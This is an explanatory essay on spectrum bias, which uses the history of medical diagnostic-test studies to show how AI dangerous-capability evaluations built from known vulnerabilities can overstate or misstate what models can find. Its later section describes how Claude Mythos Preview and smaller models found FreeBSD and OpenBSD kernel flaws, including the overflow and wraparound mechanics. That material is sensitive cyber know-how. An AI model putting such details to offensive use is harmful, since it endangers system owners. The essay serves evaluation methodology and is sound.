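# Spectrum bias in dangerous capability evaluations built from known positive cases

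## What a test built from known cases can and cannot measure

Spectrum bias is an error in a test's measured accuracy that arises when the cases or controls in a study do not match the spectrum, meaning the range of easy and hard cases, that the test is used on in practice. Physicians described it in the 1970s, after promising diagnostic tests had failed in ordinary practice. It now also affects claims about what AI models can do in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Developers and researchers often measure these capabilities with a known-positive test set, in which they chose the positive cases because these were already known to be positive, such as functions with a published vulnerability or genetic sequences from listed pathogens.

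Readers of such a test can mistake recognising a flaw for finding one, as happened in April 2026. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap language models one function from the operating system FreeBSD, which contained a flaw that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. All eight recognised the flaw. But finding a flaw in an operating system also requires picking the right function out of a huge number of others, and Fort acknowledged in the article that this had been done for the models. A forum post still reported the result under the title *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*.

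### The two-by-two table

Suppose a model is run on all 1,000 functions in a program and flags some as vulnerable, and someone then determines whether each function really is vulnerable. The method used to determine this is called the reference standard. In medicine it might be a biopsy, and in software it is often an input that crashes the program. The counts below are invented.

| | Vulnerable | Sound | Total |
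|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the test flags: 12/20, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of true negatives that the test leaves unflagged: 882/980, or 90%.
- Prevalence is the share of all units that are truly positive: 20/1,000, or 2%.
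- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged units that are truly positive: 12/110, or about 11%.
- The likelihood ratio of a positive result is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate: 0.60/0.10, or 6.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should change our estimate that a given function is vulnerable. Before the flag, the odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The flag multiplies them by 6, giving odds of 6 to 49, which is the same 11% probability as in the table.

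Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table, so an investigator can collect the two columns separately and still calculate both. Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, traces the terms to Yerushalmy, who used them in 1947 to mean the capacity to diagnose confirmed positive and confirmed negative cases correctly. Positive predictive value uses a row, so it can't be properly calculated from columns collected separately. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that the investigator has set the ratio of cases to controls, so the data no longer reflect how common the disease is.

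In many cyber test sets, every item contains a vulnerability. Such a set measures only sensitivity, so a model that flagged every function would score 100%. Requiring a working demonstration of each flaw prevents this, but the score still does not show how the model behaves on sound code.

### Why developers test on known cases

A dangerous capability evaluation tests how capable a model is of causing serious harm. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They distinguished it from alignment evaluation, which concerns a model's propensity to use its abilities harmfully. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes finding software vulnerabilities and helping someone assemble a biological weapon.

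Shevlane and colleagues propose a scheme in which developers use evaluation results to decide whether to pause a training run or restrict a release, external auditors use them to judge whether deployment is safe, and regulators and policymakers rely on the reports. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies have already added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

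The most basic reason to build these tests from known positives is that they are easier to score. An evaluator needs a reference standard to mark each answer right or wrong, and a known vulnerability usually comes with one. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of the field, identifies the public vulnerability record as the main source of ground truth. Projects such as OSS-Fuzz, which tests open-source programs with malformed input, archive the inputs that caused crashes along with the vulnerable versions of the code. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark for turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, describes such archives as "a natural starting point" for evaluating AI agents.

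The labor of building test items also favors flaws that are already easy to reproduce. The survey *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that most executable benchmarks hold between tens and a few hundred items, because researchers rebuild each software environment by hand. The survey's exception is *CyberGym* (2025), which has 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. It could grow that large because OSS-Fuzz had already produced an input that triggers each flaw. No such input is public for roughly four in five publicly listed vulnerabilities.

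So the cases that are practical to turn into tests are a minority, and probably not a random one. This selection is unusually easy to see in *CVE-Factory* (2026), which describes a system for turning public vulnerability reports into test tasks. Its builders scored each report on how reproducible it looked. Reports with a public demonstration or a patch scored higher, and those that needed special hardware or proprietary software scored lower. The builders kept 554 reports from May to December 2025, while the public list gained 7,152 entries in December alone. The scoring criteria are sensible for tasks that must run in a Linux container, but they leave out firmware and much commercial software, which attackers also care about.

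Using known cases also limits the harm a test can do. Finding an already patched flaw again gives an attacker little that is new. A search of current software can turn up live vulnerabilities that someone must then disclose and fix, and the CyberGym researchers found 34. A direct test in biology would be more dangerous still, so evaluators use question sets instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. One of the policy's danger thresholds is a model that enables a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. The preliminary evaluation includes accuracy on open-source biology benchmarks, while laboratory experiments with people appear only as a more ambitious later step.

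A known-positive test set works well for repeating the same measurement on many systems. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities that AI systems had already discovered, distinguishes itself from a running census of such discoveries. The census measures what systems find in the wild, whereas the benchmark measures whether a scanner can find a fixed set of flaws again. The restriction to known flaws remains even when the tasks are more realistic. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended testing to the whole path from discovery to patch, but its 920 cases still come from vulnerabilities that somebody had already recorded.

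### How medicine found the problem

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of investigations to learn why many diagnostic tests had proved valueless after an optimistic introduction. They concluded that a trustworthy study must include a broad spectrum of patients, both with and without the disease, and that the people who interpret the test must work independently of those who establish the true diagnosis. Their two examples of early optimism followed by disillusionment were the carcinoembryonic antigen test and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test.

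Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is a substance first isolated from bowel tumours and fetal gut. *How to Use an Article About a Diagnostic Test*, by Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, describes an early study that found CEA in the blood of 35 of 36 patients with known, advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, and not in healthy people. When later investigators tested people with earlier-stage cancers and people with other bowel disorders, the test's accuracy fell sharply, and doctors stopped using it to diagnose or screen for the disease.

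One of the follow-up studies shows how much specificity depends on the controls. LeBel, Deodhar and Brown, in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*, tested 154 patients in Cleveland with an improved version of the assay. It was positive in 46 of 56 patients with colorectal cancer (82%), 2 of 14 healthy people, and 28 of 38 patients with colitis, ileitis or diverticulitis. Its specificity is therefore 86% with the healthy people as controls, but 26% with the patients who had inflamed bowels. The groups are small, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance, and people with bowel trouble are the ones a doctor would want to test.

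Even colitis covers a range of severity. Another team had found only one positive result among 41 colitis patients, and that patient proved to have a carcinoma. LeBel and colleagues suggested that the results differed because their own patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, while the other team's were mostly outpatients.

The fall in sensitivity from 35 in 36 is harder to interpret, because part of it may have come from the assay and not from the patients. An earlier round in Cleveland had detected only 65% of colorectal cancers, but technical problems had spoiled many of its samples, and LeBel and colleagues saw no relation between tumour stage and antigen level. But *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers*, a much later review, pooled the published studies and arrived at a sensitivity of 53%, far below the early figure, and a specificity of 86%.

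The nitro-blue tetrazolium test uses a dye that some white blood cells turn blue. In 1967 physicians used it to identify an inherited immune disorder, since healthy people's cells could change the dye and the patients' cells could not. A year later, the test was proposed as a way to distinguish bacterial infections from other illnesses. This use requires distinguishing one group of sick people from another, and the test's success at distinguishing patients from healthy people is weak evidence that it can do this.

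The independence condition guards against letting the result of one test influence how another is read. Jaeschke and colleagues remark that once doctors have seen a nodule on a computed tomography scan, they also see it on the chest X-ray, where they had missed it before. Known-positive test sets meet this condition fairly well, because somebody documented the vulnerability before the model looked for it. The condition is harder to meet when a reviewer must judge a new finding after reading the model's persuasive account of it. Known-positive test sets are weak on the spectrum condition.

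### Three distortions

Readers often run together three different ways in which a test score can mislead. The invented table above can show each of them.

Unrepresentative cases and controls change sensitivity and specificity themselves. Suppose 10 of the 20 vulnerable functions have textbook flaws and the model flags 9 of them, while the other 10 have subtle flaws and it flags 3. Suppose also that 800 of the sound functions look harmless and the model flags 8 of them, while the other 180 look dangerous and it flags 90. An evaluator who builds a test set from textbook flaws and harmless-looking code will measure a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The likelihood ratio will be 90, compared with 6 for the whole program. These figures are correct for the functions in the set, so some authors, including Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk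 prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, call this a spectrum effect instead of a bias.

A test with the wrong prevalence can still measure sensitivity and specificity accurately, but its positive predictive value will be wrong. For example, if a test contains 100 vulnerable and 100 sound functions, all perfectly representative, and the model flags 60 of the vulnerable ones and 10 of the sound ones, then 86% of its flags are correct. In the full program, only 11% of the flags were correct, even though the model was equally skilled, because vulnerable functions were much rarer there.

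Selective checking, which statisticians call verification bias, happens when the test's own result decides which units the reference standard examines. If reviewers check all 110 flagged functions but only a random half of the rest, they will find 4 of the 8 missed vulnerabilities and confirm 441 of the 882 sound functions. Sensitivity will then appear to be 12/16, or 75%, and specificity 441/539, or 82%, when the true values are 60% and 90%. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, describe the same effects in medicine, where this bias makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Positive predictive value is unaffected because the reviewers checked every flagged function.

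In practice, the distortions tend to occur together. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare, so a change in prevalence often comes with a change in spectrum. All three distortions differ from training-data contamination, in which a model has memorised the test items, because they would remain even if nobody had published any of the items before the test.

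### Two kinds of claim

People use these evaluations to argue either that a system has a dangerous capability or that it lacks one. Easy cases can make the first claim look better supported than it is, and unusually hard cases can do the same for the second. Newman and Kohn point out a similar problem in medicine, where a study with too many mild cases of a disease will understate a test's sensitivity.

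One confirmed discovery in a full codebase, without hints, shows that a system can sometimes make such discoveries, but no number of failures shows as firmly that it cannot. Developers still have to make claims about what their systems cannot do. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for instance, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it has since superseded, did not reach any of the company's critical capability levels. Google also reported that the model could help significantly more with cyberattacks than previous Gemini models could, and announced more frequent testing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says more generally that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

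Fort's FreeBSD result supports the claim that cheap models can recognise the flaw when given the function that contains it, but it did not show whether they could find it in the operating system. Fort's company, AISLE, later reported in *System Over Model* that a simple system built on small models had scanned entire codebases and found new FreeBSD bugs, which the maintainers confirmed.

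## Why drawing cases and controls from separate pools inflates accuracy

Most of a diagnostic test's mistakes involve people who only just have the disease or only just lack it. Some studies compare obvious patients with obviously healthy people, whom Pavlou and colleagues call "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". These studies leave out the borderline people, so they overstate the accuracy doctors will see in practice.

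### Errors cluster near the threshold

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the mechanism with a trait that varies continuously, such as fasting blood glucose. A person has diabetes if their true glucose level is 7.0 mmol/L or higher. A laboratory can only estimate the true level, with some error, and the test is positive when the estimate is 7.0 or higher.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L (an invented figure). A patient whose true level is 7.1 will get a reading below 7.0 about 42% of the time. The chance of a miss falls to about 2% at a true level of 8.0 and about 1 in 30,000 at 9.0. Likewise, a healthy person at 6.9 has a 42% chance of a false alarm, and one at 5.0 has almost none. If half of a doctor's diabetic patients were at 7.1 and half at 9.0, the test would detect about 79% of them. A study that recruited only the patients at 9.0 would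 measure a sensitivity of almost 100% for the same test.

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this for two kinds of population. In one, the true levels form a single bell curve, and they changed the prevalence by shifting the whole curve relative to the threshold. When only 2.3% of people have the disease, nearly all of those people are just above the threshold, so the test misses many of them. As the curve shifts upward, sensitivity rises because more of the sick people are far above the threshold, but specificity falls because more of the healthy people are just below it. Across the simulated range, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30 percentage points, and the likelihood ratios varied tenfold.

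The other population's distribution has two humps, with few people between them. At a prevalence of 20%, the test's sensitivity is 85% in the single-hump population and 98% in the two-hump population, and its specificity is 95% and 99% respectively. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that a study could produce two humps by taking its cases from a hospital and its controls from the community.

Besides measurement error, conditions that resemble the target disease can cause false alarms, because few markers are specific to a single disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood that helps doctors diagnose heart failure but can also rise in kidney failure. If all the controls in a study are healthy, none of them has kidney failure, and the study will overestimate the test's specificity. Usher-Smith and colleagues also imagine researchers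 trying out a pregnancy test at an antenatal clinic, where most of the women are either definitely pregnant or friends and relatives of the patients. The test will do better there than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

The argument requires only that some items are easier to classify than others and that the test set contains too many of the easy ones. It can therefore apply to software, even though software has no equivalent of the 7.0 threshold because a function either contains a given flaw or doesn't.

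### A worked example

Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical family doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection. The doctor would use it on patients with coughs, sore throats and similar symptoms, about 10% of whom have a bacterial infection. One published report describes a case-control study, with 40 cases from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, in which the test had a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another describes a study in the general population, in which the test had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%.

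The table shows what each pair of figures implies for 1,000 of the doctor's patients, 100 of them infected.

| | Using the case-control figures | Using the general-population figures |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive | 97 | 72 |
| Infected, negative | 3 | 28 |
| Not infected, positive | 27 | 72 |
| Not infected, negative | 873 | 828 |
| Positive predictive value | 97/124 = 78% | 72/144 = 50% |

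According to the case-control figures, a patient who tests positive probably has a bacterial infection, so antibiotics look sensible. The chance of infection is only about even according to the general-population figures. Among patients who test negative, 0.3% would be infected according to the case-control figures and 3.3% according to the general-population figures.

The 78% already includes a correction for prevalence. In the case-control study, 40% of the participants were infected, so about 96% of the positive results would have been correct. Adjusting to the doctor's own prevalence of 10% lowers this to 78%, and the further drop to 50% comes entirely from the change in patients. An evaluator who reweights a benchmark score to a realistic prevalence therefore removes only part of the inflation.

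### One gate or two

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe the ways into a study as gates. In a case-control or two-gate design, people with an established diagnosis enter through one gate and people without the disease through another. In a single-gate design, everyone who meets one criterion, such as visiting a clinic with a persistent cough, enters together, and the researchers find out afterwards who has the disease.

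Epidemiologists also use case-control studies to look for the causes of disease, for example by asking lung cancer patients and healthy people how much they used to smoke. Rutjes and colleagues caution that these differ from diagnostic studies. In a study of causes, time passes between the exposure and the disease, whereas a study of accuracy compares test results with who has the disease at the time of the test.

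A study with two gates would still measure sensitivity and specificity correctly if it drew its cases at random from all the sick people in the target population and its controls at random from everyone else in it. Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) applied this principle in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*. They excluded case-control studies from their analysis unless both the cases and the controls came from the target population.

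Random samples of this kind are hard to get, because people with an established diagnosis are those whose illness someone recognised. Publicly listed vulnerabilities have the same limitation, since each is a flaw that some person or tool has already found. The pool is missing the flaws that nobody has found yet, which matter most to a claim about discovering new vulnerabilities.

Researchers still use two gates because a single gate can be very expensive. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, a single-gate study must examine about 100,000 people to find 100 cases. In *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues report that they had to use two gates to evaluate hearing screening for children starting school because prevalence was very low. They add that two-gate designs are not recommended as the main evaluation of a test, except at the very beginning.

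Rutjes and colleagues also see a use for easy cases at that early stage. If a test cannot tell advanced disease from good health, its developers can drop it without paying for a larger study. When a case-control study is meant to judge how the test performs overall in the clinic, Rutjes and colleagues want it to mimic a single-gate study closely.

A benchmark that takes vulnerable functions from the public record and sound functions from somewhere else has a two-gate design, meaning that it selects cases and controls separately. Many cyber test sets contain only vulnerable items, so they have no controls at all. Medical AI has already run into the problem with separate selection. Pavlou and colleagues cite Park's warning that case-control studies give an AI algorithm a clean division between sick and healthy, while real patients often have other illnesses or conditions that mimic the disease.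 This clean division may inflate the algorithm's measured performance.

### Measuring the inflation

To compare study designs across many different tests, it helps to have a single number for accuracy. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a flag among positives divided by the odds of a flag among negatives:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [(1 − specificity) / specificity]

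In the invented program from the previous section, the model flagged 12 vulnerable functions and missed 8, so the odds of a flag were 1.5. It flagged 98 sound functions and did not flag 882, so the odds were 1/9. The diagnostic odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 1/9, or 13.5. A test that flagged both groups equally often would have a ratio of 1. According to *Using the Diagnostic Odds Ratio to Select Patterns*, a study of clinical data mining, Glas and colleagues proposed the ratio as a single indicator of diagnostic performance.

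Summarizing accuracy in one number hides any error that raises sensitivity while lowering specificity. In the earlier example of selective checking, sensitivity was overestimated and specificity underestimated, but the diagnostic odds ratio was still 13.5.

The relative diagnostic odds ratio is a test's diagnostic odds ratio in studies with a particular design flaw divided by its diagnostic odds ratio in studies without that flaw. A value of 1 means the flaw makes no difference on average, and a value of 3 means the diagnostic odds ratio is on average three times as high in studies with the flaw.

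In 1999 researchers published such a comparison, covering 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests from 184 studies. Evaluations that tested a group of sick people and a separate control group had a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.5. This was the largest effect of any flaw in the analysis, followed by using different reference standards for positive and negative results, at 2.2. Letting the people who applied the reference standard know the test result had an effect of 1.3. Pavlou and colleagues still cite the 3.0 figure as the evidence that case-control designs overestimate performance threefold. Of the 218 evaluations, 15 met all eight of the researchers' quality criteria.

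Another team repeated the analysis in 2006 with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which the 1999 team had used. Only five studies, from two of the meta-analyses, compared severe cases with healthy controls. The estimate for this design was higher than in 1999, at 4.9, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this result alone is compatible with no inflation. The inflation was severe for a laboratory test for a type of bacterial infection and much smaller for CAGE, a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

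A test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4, or 16. The table shows how accurate the test would appear if a flawed study multiplied that ratio, assuming that the inflation affects sensitivity and specificity equally.

| | Diagnostic odds ratio | Sensitivity and specificity | Positive predictive value at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True performance | 16 | 80% | 31% |
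| Inflated 3.0 times | 48 | about 87% | 43% |
| Inflated 4.9 times | 78 | about 90% | 50% |

The ends of the 1999 interval, 2.0 and 4.5, correspond to about 85% and 89%. A tripled odds ratio looks like a modest gain in sensitivity and specificity, but it cuts the false alarm rate from 20% to 13%. When most of the people or functions tested are negative, this substantially increases the share of flags that are correct.

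These averages are much smaller than the inflation in the family doctor example, where the diagnostic odds ratio is about 1,045 in the case-control study and about 30 in the general population, a factor of 35. The example shows how the error works but exaggerates its usual size.

Individual reviews do sometimes find large differences between study designs. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* (2022) pooled evaluations of blood tests for IgM, an early type of antibody. Sensitivity was 93.1% and specificity 99.3% in case-control studies, compared with 83.2% and 96.1% in studies with a full or partial cohort design. The false alarm rate was therefore more than five times as high in the cohort studies. For IgG, a longer-lasting antibody, the case-control studies had a higher specificity (99.8% against 94.6%) but almost the same sensitivity.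 The studies may have used different test kits, so study design may not explain the whole gap.

### Evidence that points the other way

A larger analysis in 2008 covered 705 studies from 49 meta-analyses and found no statistically significant average effect of case-control design. The only design feature with a significant effect was the use of different reference standards for different patients. The researchers did not conclude that the other features are harmless, because their effects varied substantially between meta-analyses and were hard to predict. Averaging dilutes such effects, so the null result is weaker evidence against inflation than it first appears. The variation also makes it unwise to divide every case-control result by 3.0.

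Selection can also lower measured accuracy. In the 2006 analysis, studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms, had a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 0.5, with an interval of 0.3 to 0.9. The 80% test from the table would look like a 74% test in such a study. The researchers tentatively suggested that doctors may not order the test when a patient almost certainly has the disease or almost certainly doesn't. That would leave the patients in between, on whom a test makes most of its errors.

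*Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests that detect DNA from the tuberculosis bacterium in tissue or pus. The main analysis pooled nine studies and gave a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of almost 100%. Excluding the four studies with overt control groups changed these figures little, to 80% and 99%, and the diagnostic odds ratio rose from 213 to 280. If the control groups had inflated accuracy, excluding those studies should have lowered it.

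However, only five studies remained, and the interval around the 280 runs from 69 to 1,130. Specificity also had little room to change. Several of the studies had no false positives, and a test for a bacterium's DNA is probably less likely to give a false positive on a similar disease than a test for a general sign of illness. The choice of reference standard mattered far more in this review. With bacterial culture alone as the standard, specificity was 62%, because culture misses many real infections and Ye and colleagues had to count correct positive results for those infections as false positives.

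*Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* (2026), a review of AI systems that detect dying bone in the hip, reports the reverse of the expected pattern. The pooled diagnostic odds ratio was 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies whose controls had other diseases. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two sets of studies tested different systems on different images, and the systems tested on the harder controls may have been better.

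To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers have to run the same test on several control groups. LeBel and colleagues did this for the carcinoembryonic antigen assay and found far lower specificity when the controls were bowel patients than when they were healthy people. Such comparisons are more informative about the mechanism than regressions across hundreds of unrelated studies, though each covers only one test.

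*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence for an effect of case-control design. It also found that the various sources of bias generally affected sensitivity more than specificity. Some current reviews account for case-control bias in their methods. *Diagnostic accuracy of surveillance tests for hepatocellular carcinoma in cirrhosis* (2026), for example, repeated its main analysis with only single-gate studies, on the grounds that two-gate designs are known to overestimate accuracy.

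The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the error than for its size. Combining clear cases with healthy controls usually inflates a test's measured accuracy, but the amount depends on how many hard cases and misleading controls the test would encounter in use. Medical figures don't provide that amount for an AI vulnerability finder.

### Accuracy that moves with prevalence

Sensitivity and specificity also vary among single-gate studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 2013 reanalysis of 23 meta-analyses, which excluded case-control studies because their prevalence is artificial. In about a third of the meta-analyses, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with disease prevalence. Between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points.

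The clearest example concerned CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. In the study with the lowest prevalence, 25%, the estimated sensitivity was 69% and the specificity 97%. At the highest prevalence, 82%, they were 98% and 58%. The positive likelihood ratio fell from about 25 to about 2 as prevalence rose. If a doctor's patients have a 30% chance of a clot before the scan, a positive result raises it to 89% using the likelihood ratio for that prevalence, but to 73% using the ratio from a study in which 57% of patients had clots.

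Prevalence cannot directly cause such shifts, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease and specificity only from people who don't. The 2013 researchers suggested that other factors, such as the mix of patients, change prevalence and accuracy together. For example, disease is more common on a hospital ward than in a family practice, and the ward's patients, both with and without the disease, differ from those a family doctor sees.

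The 2013 reanalysis found a systematic pattern only for specificity, which tended to be lower where the disease was more common. A much larger 2023 analysis of 6,909 studies found one for sensitivity too. Tests in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence had 1.47 times the odds of detecting a true case, and 0.47 times the odds of correctly clearing a person without the disease, as tests in the quarter with the lowest. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity at low prevalence would have about 85% and 65% at high prevalence. This matches the single-hump simulation.

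But when Vijfschagt and colleagues compared 13 tests in patients already referred to a specialist and in patients not yet referred, they concluded that there is no universal pattern. Estimated sensitivity was higher in patients without a referral for all seven signs and symptoms analyzed, by as much as 30 percentage points for fits of coughing as a sign of whooping cough. The standard expectation is the reverse, because referred patients are thought to have more pronounced disease. A stool test for bowel disease matched that expectation, with a sensitivity 7 or 11 points lower in patients without a referral, depending on the cutoff. Many of these differences are uncertain, and among the signs and symptoms the confidence intervals overlapped for all but one, loss of smell as a sign of COVID-19.

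Vulnerabilities are much rarer in a working codebase than in a benchmark, which is a good reason to expect the model's sensitivity and specificity to be different in the codebase. But we can't correct the benchmark score by reasoning from this alone, because we don't know which of the two will change, or by how much.

### Bias or effect

If accuracy naturally varies between populations, "bias" may be the wrong word. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, proposed "spectrum effect" instead. They regarded the variation as heterogeneity that investigators should measure, and recommended estimating sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios separately for each subgroup. Usher-Smith and colleagues agree, arguing that the variation is inherent in how tests work. They also point out that Ransohoff and Feinstein never explicitly used the term "spectrum bias" in the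 1978 paper that gave rise to it.

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, keep both terms but define them differently, following earlier work by Goehring and colleagues. A spectrum effect is any difference in sensitivity or specificity between subgroups. It leads to a spectrum bias when the likelihood ratios also differ, because a doctor who applies the overall figures to everyone will then get the probability of disease wrong. They concede that "bias" may mislead readers, who usually take it to mean a badly designed study.

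Elie and Coste tested this distinction on data from 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test. Every woman also had a colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Among women who came for routine screening, the smear had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. Among women referred by a doctor because of an earlier abnormal smear, its sensitivity was 93% and its specificity was 60%. The positive likelihood ratio was 12.3 in the screening group and 2.3 in the referral group, so by Elie and Coste's definition this is a spectrum bias as well as a spectrum effect.

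Some of the gap came from the people who read the smears. When two pathologists read each slide separately without knowing the patient's history, the likelihood ratios were closer together, at 9.0 and 3.9, and the setting no longer had a significant influence on them in the full statistical model. Elie and Coste attribute the difference between the routine and blind readings to the routine readers' knowledge of which patients were already under suspicion.

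Their distinction between an effect and a bias is less clear than it sounds. For any test that is better than chance, the positive and negative likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity exactly, so if sensitivity or specificity really changes between two groups, at least one of the ratios must change too. An effect can therefore occur without a bias only when the change in the likelihood ratios is too small to detect, or when the doctor uses only the ratio that stayed the same. In the smear data, for example, age influenced sensitivity and specificity in the routine readings but did not significantly influence the likelihood ratios in the full model, even though the raw positive likelihood ratios were 11.7 for women under 35 and 6.8 for older women.

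The choice between the two vocabularies matters little in practice, because both sides object to applying one group's figures to another group. Mulherin and Miller's separate estimates would make this harder to do, and would let a reader work out the figure for a different mix of cases. The invented model finds 90% of textbook flaws and 30% of subtle ones, so its overall sensitivity would be 60% on a program with equal numbers of each, but 36% on one where nine out of ten flaws were subtle.

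## What changes when the model is handed the vulnerable function

In April and May 2026, several groups tested language models on the flaws that Anthropic had used to present Claude Mythos Preview. Some gave the models a single function, some a whole file, and one an entire operating system kernel. Comparing their results shows how much of the work of finding a flaw is deciding where to look.

### How Mythos Preview searched

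Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. They could describe only a few because over 99% were still unpatched. They had turned to unknown flaws because the model scored close to the maximum on most of their benchmarks, and because a model that finds a published flaw may be reproducing it from its training data.

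The researchers put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check for possible bugs, and reported either nothing or a bug with a demonstration. To keep many copies of the model from finding the same bug, the researchers assigned each copy a different file, in order from most to least likely to contain an interesting flaw. The model had first rated the files for this from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that parses data from the internet might get a 5. A final copy filtered out trivial reports.

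Most of the later dispute concerns two of the flaws. The one in FreeBSD, listed publicly as CVE-2026-4747, is in code that authenticates users of a network file server. The code copies up to 400 bytes sent by the user into a 128-byte area of memory with only 96 bytes free. The other 304 bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, which an attacker can use to take over the machine. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working attack after several hours of scanning hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system.

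The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can report which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each range was plausible but did not check the start. This is usually harmless, but the numbers that mark positions in the data are 32 bits long and wrap around to zero. If an attacker picks a start about two billion away from the real position, two comparisons that should contradict each other both come out true. The kernel then deletes the only entry in a list, tries to append another, and crashes.

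A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides this flaw. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Much of the difference between the two sums comes from having to search without knowing where the flaw was.

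### One function at a time

Fort's isolated-function test removed this search, and all eight small or cheap models recognised the FreeBSD flaw. Fort sent each model one request, without tools. The request included the function and the information that the code handles credentials from the network and that their length comes from the incoming packet. Seven models calculated that 96 bytes of space remained. DeepSeek R1 counted two more fields and calculated 88, which Fort thinks matches the real memory layout more closely.

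The same eight models did much worse on the OpenBSD function, where Fort's grades ran from A+ to F. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, worked out the whole chain of errors. Kimi K2 got part of it, and Qwen3 32B called the code robust, although it had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly. Most of the models could not complete the chain even though the prompt contained a large hint about what is arguably the hardest step. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, quotes the prompt's instruction to consider how the comparisons behave when the numbers wrap around.

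Fort describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and notes that none of the models could run code or try again.

### The patched twin

After Fort published the article, Chase Brower pointed out on X that one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-20b, still reported a vulnerability when given the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran both the original function and the repaired version through six models, three times each.

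| | Original | Patched twin |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as vulnerable | 18 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 6 |

Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 33%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 1 divided by the false positive rate of 12/18, or 1.5, so a flag is weak evidence. If we thought the original and patched versions were equally likely, a flag would raise the probability of the original from 50% to 60%. If we had started at 10%, it would raise the probability to about 14%.

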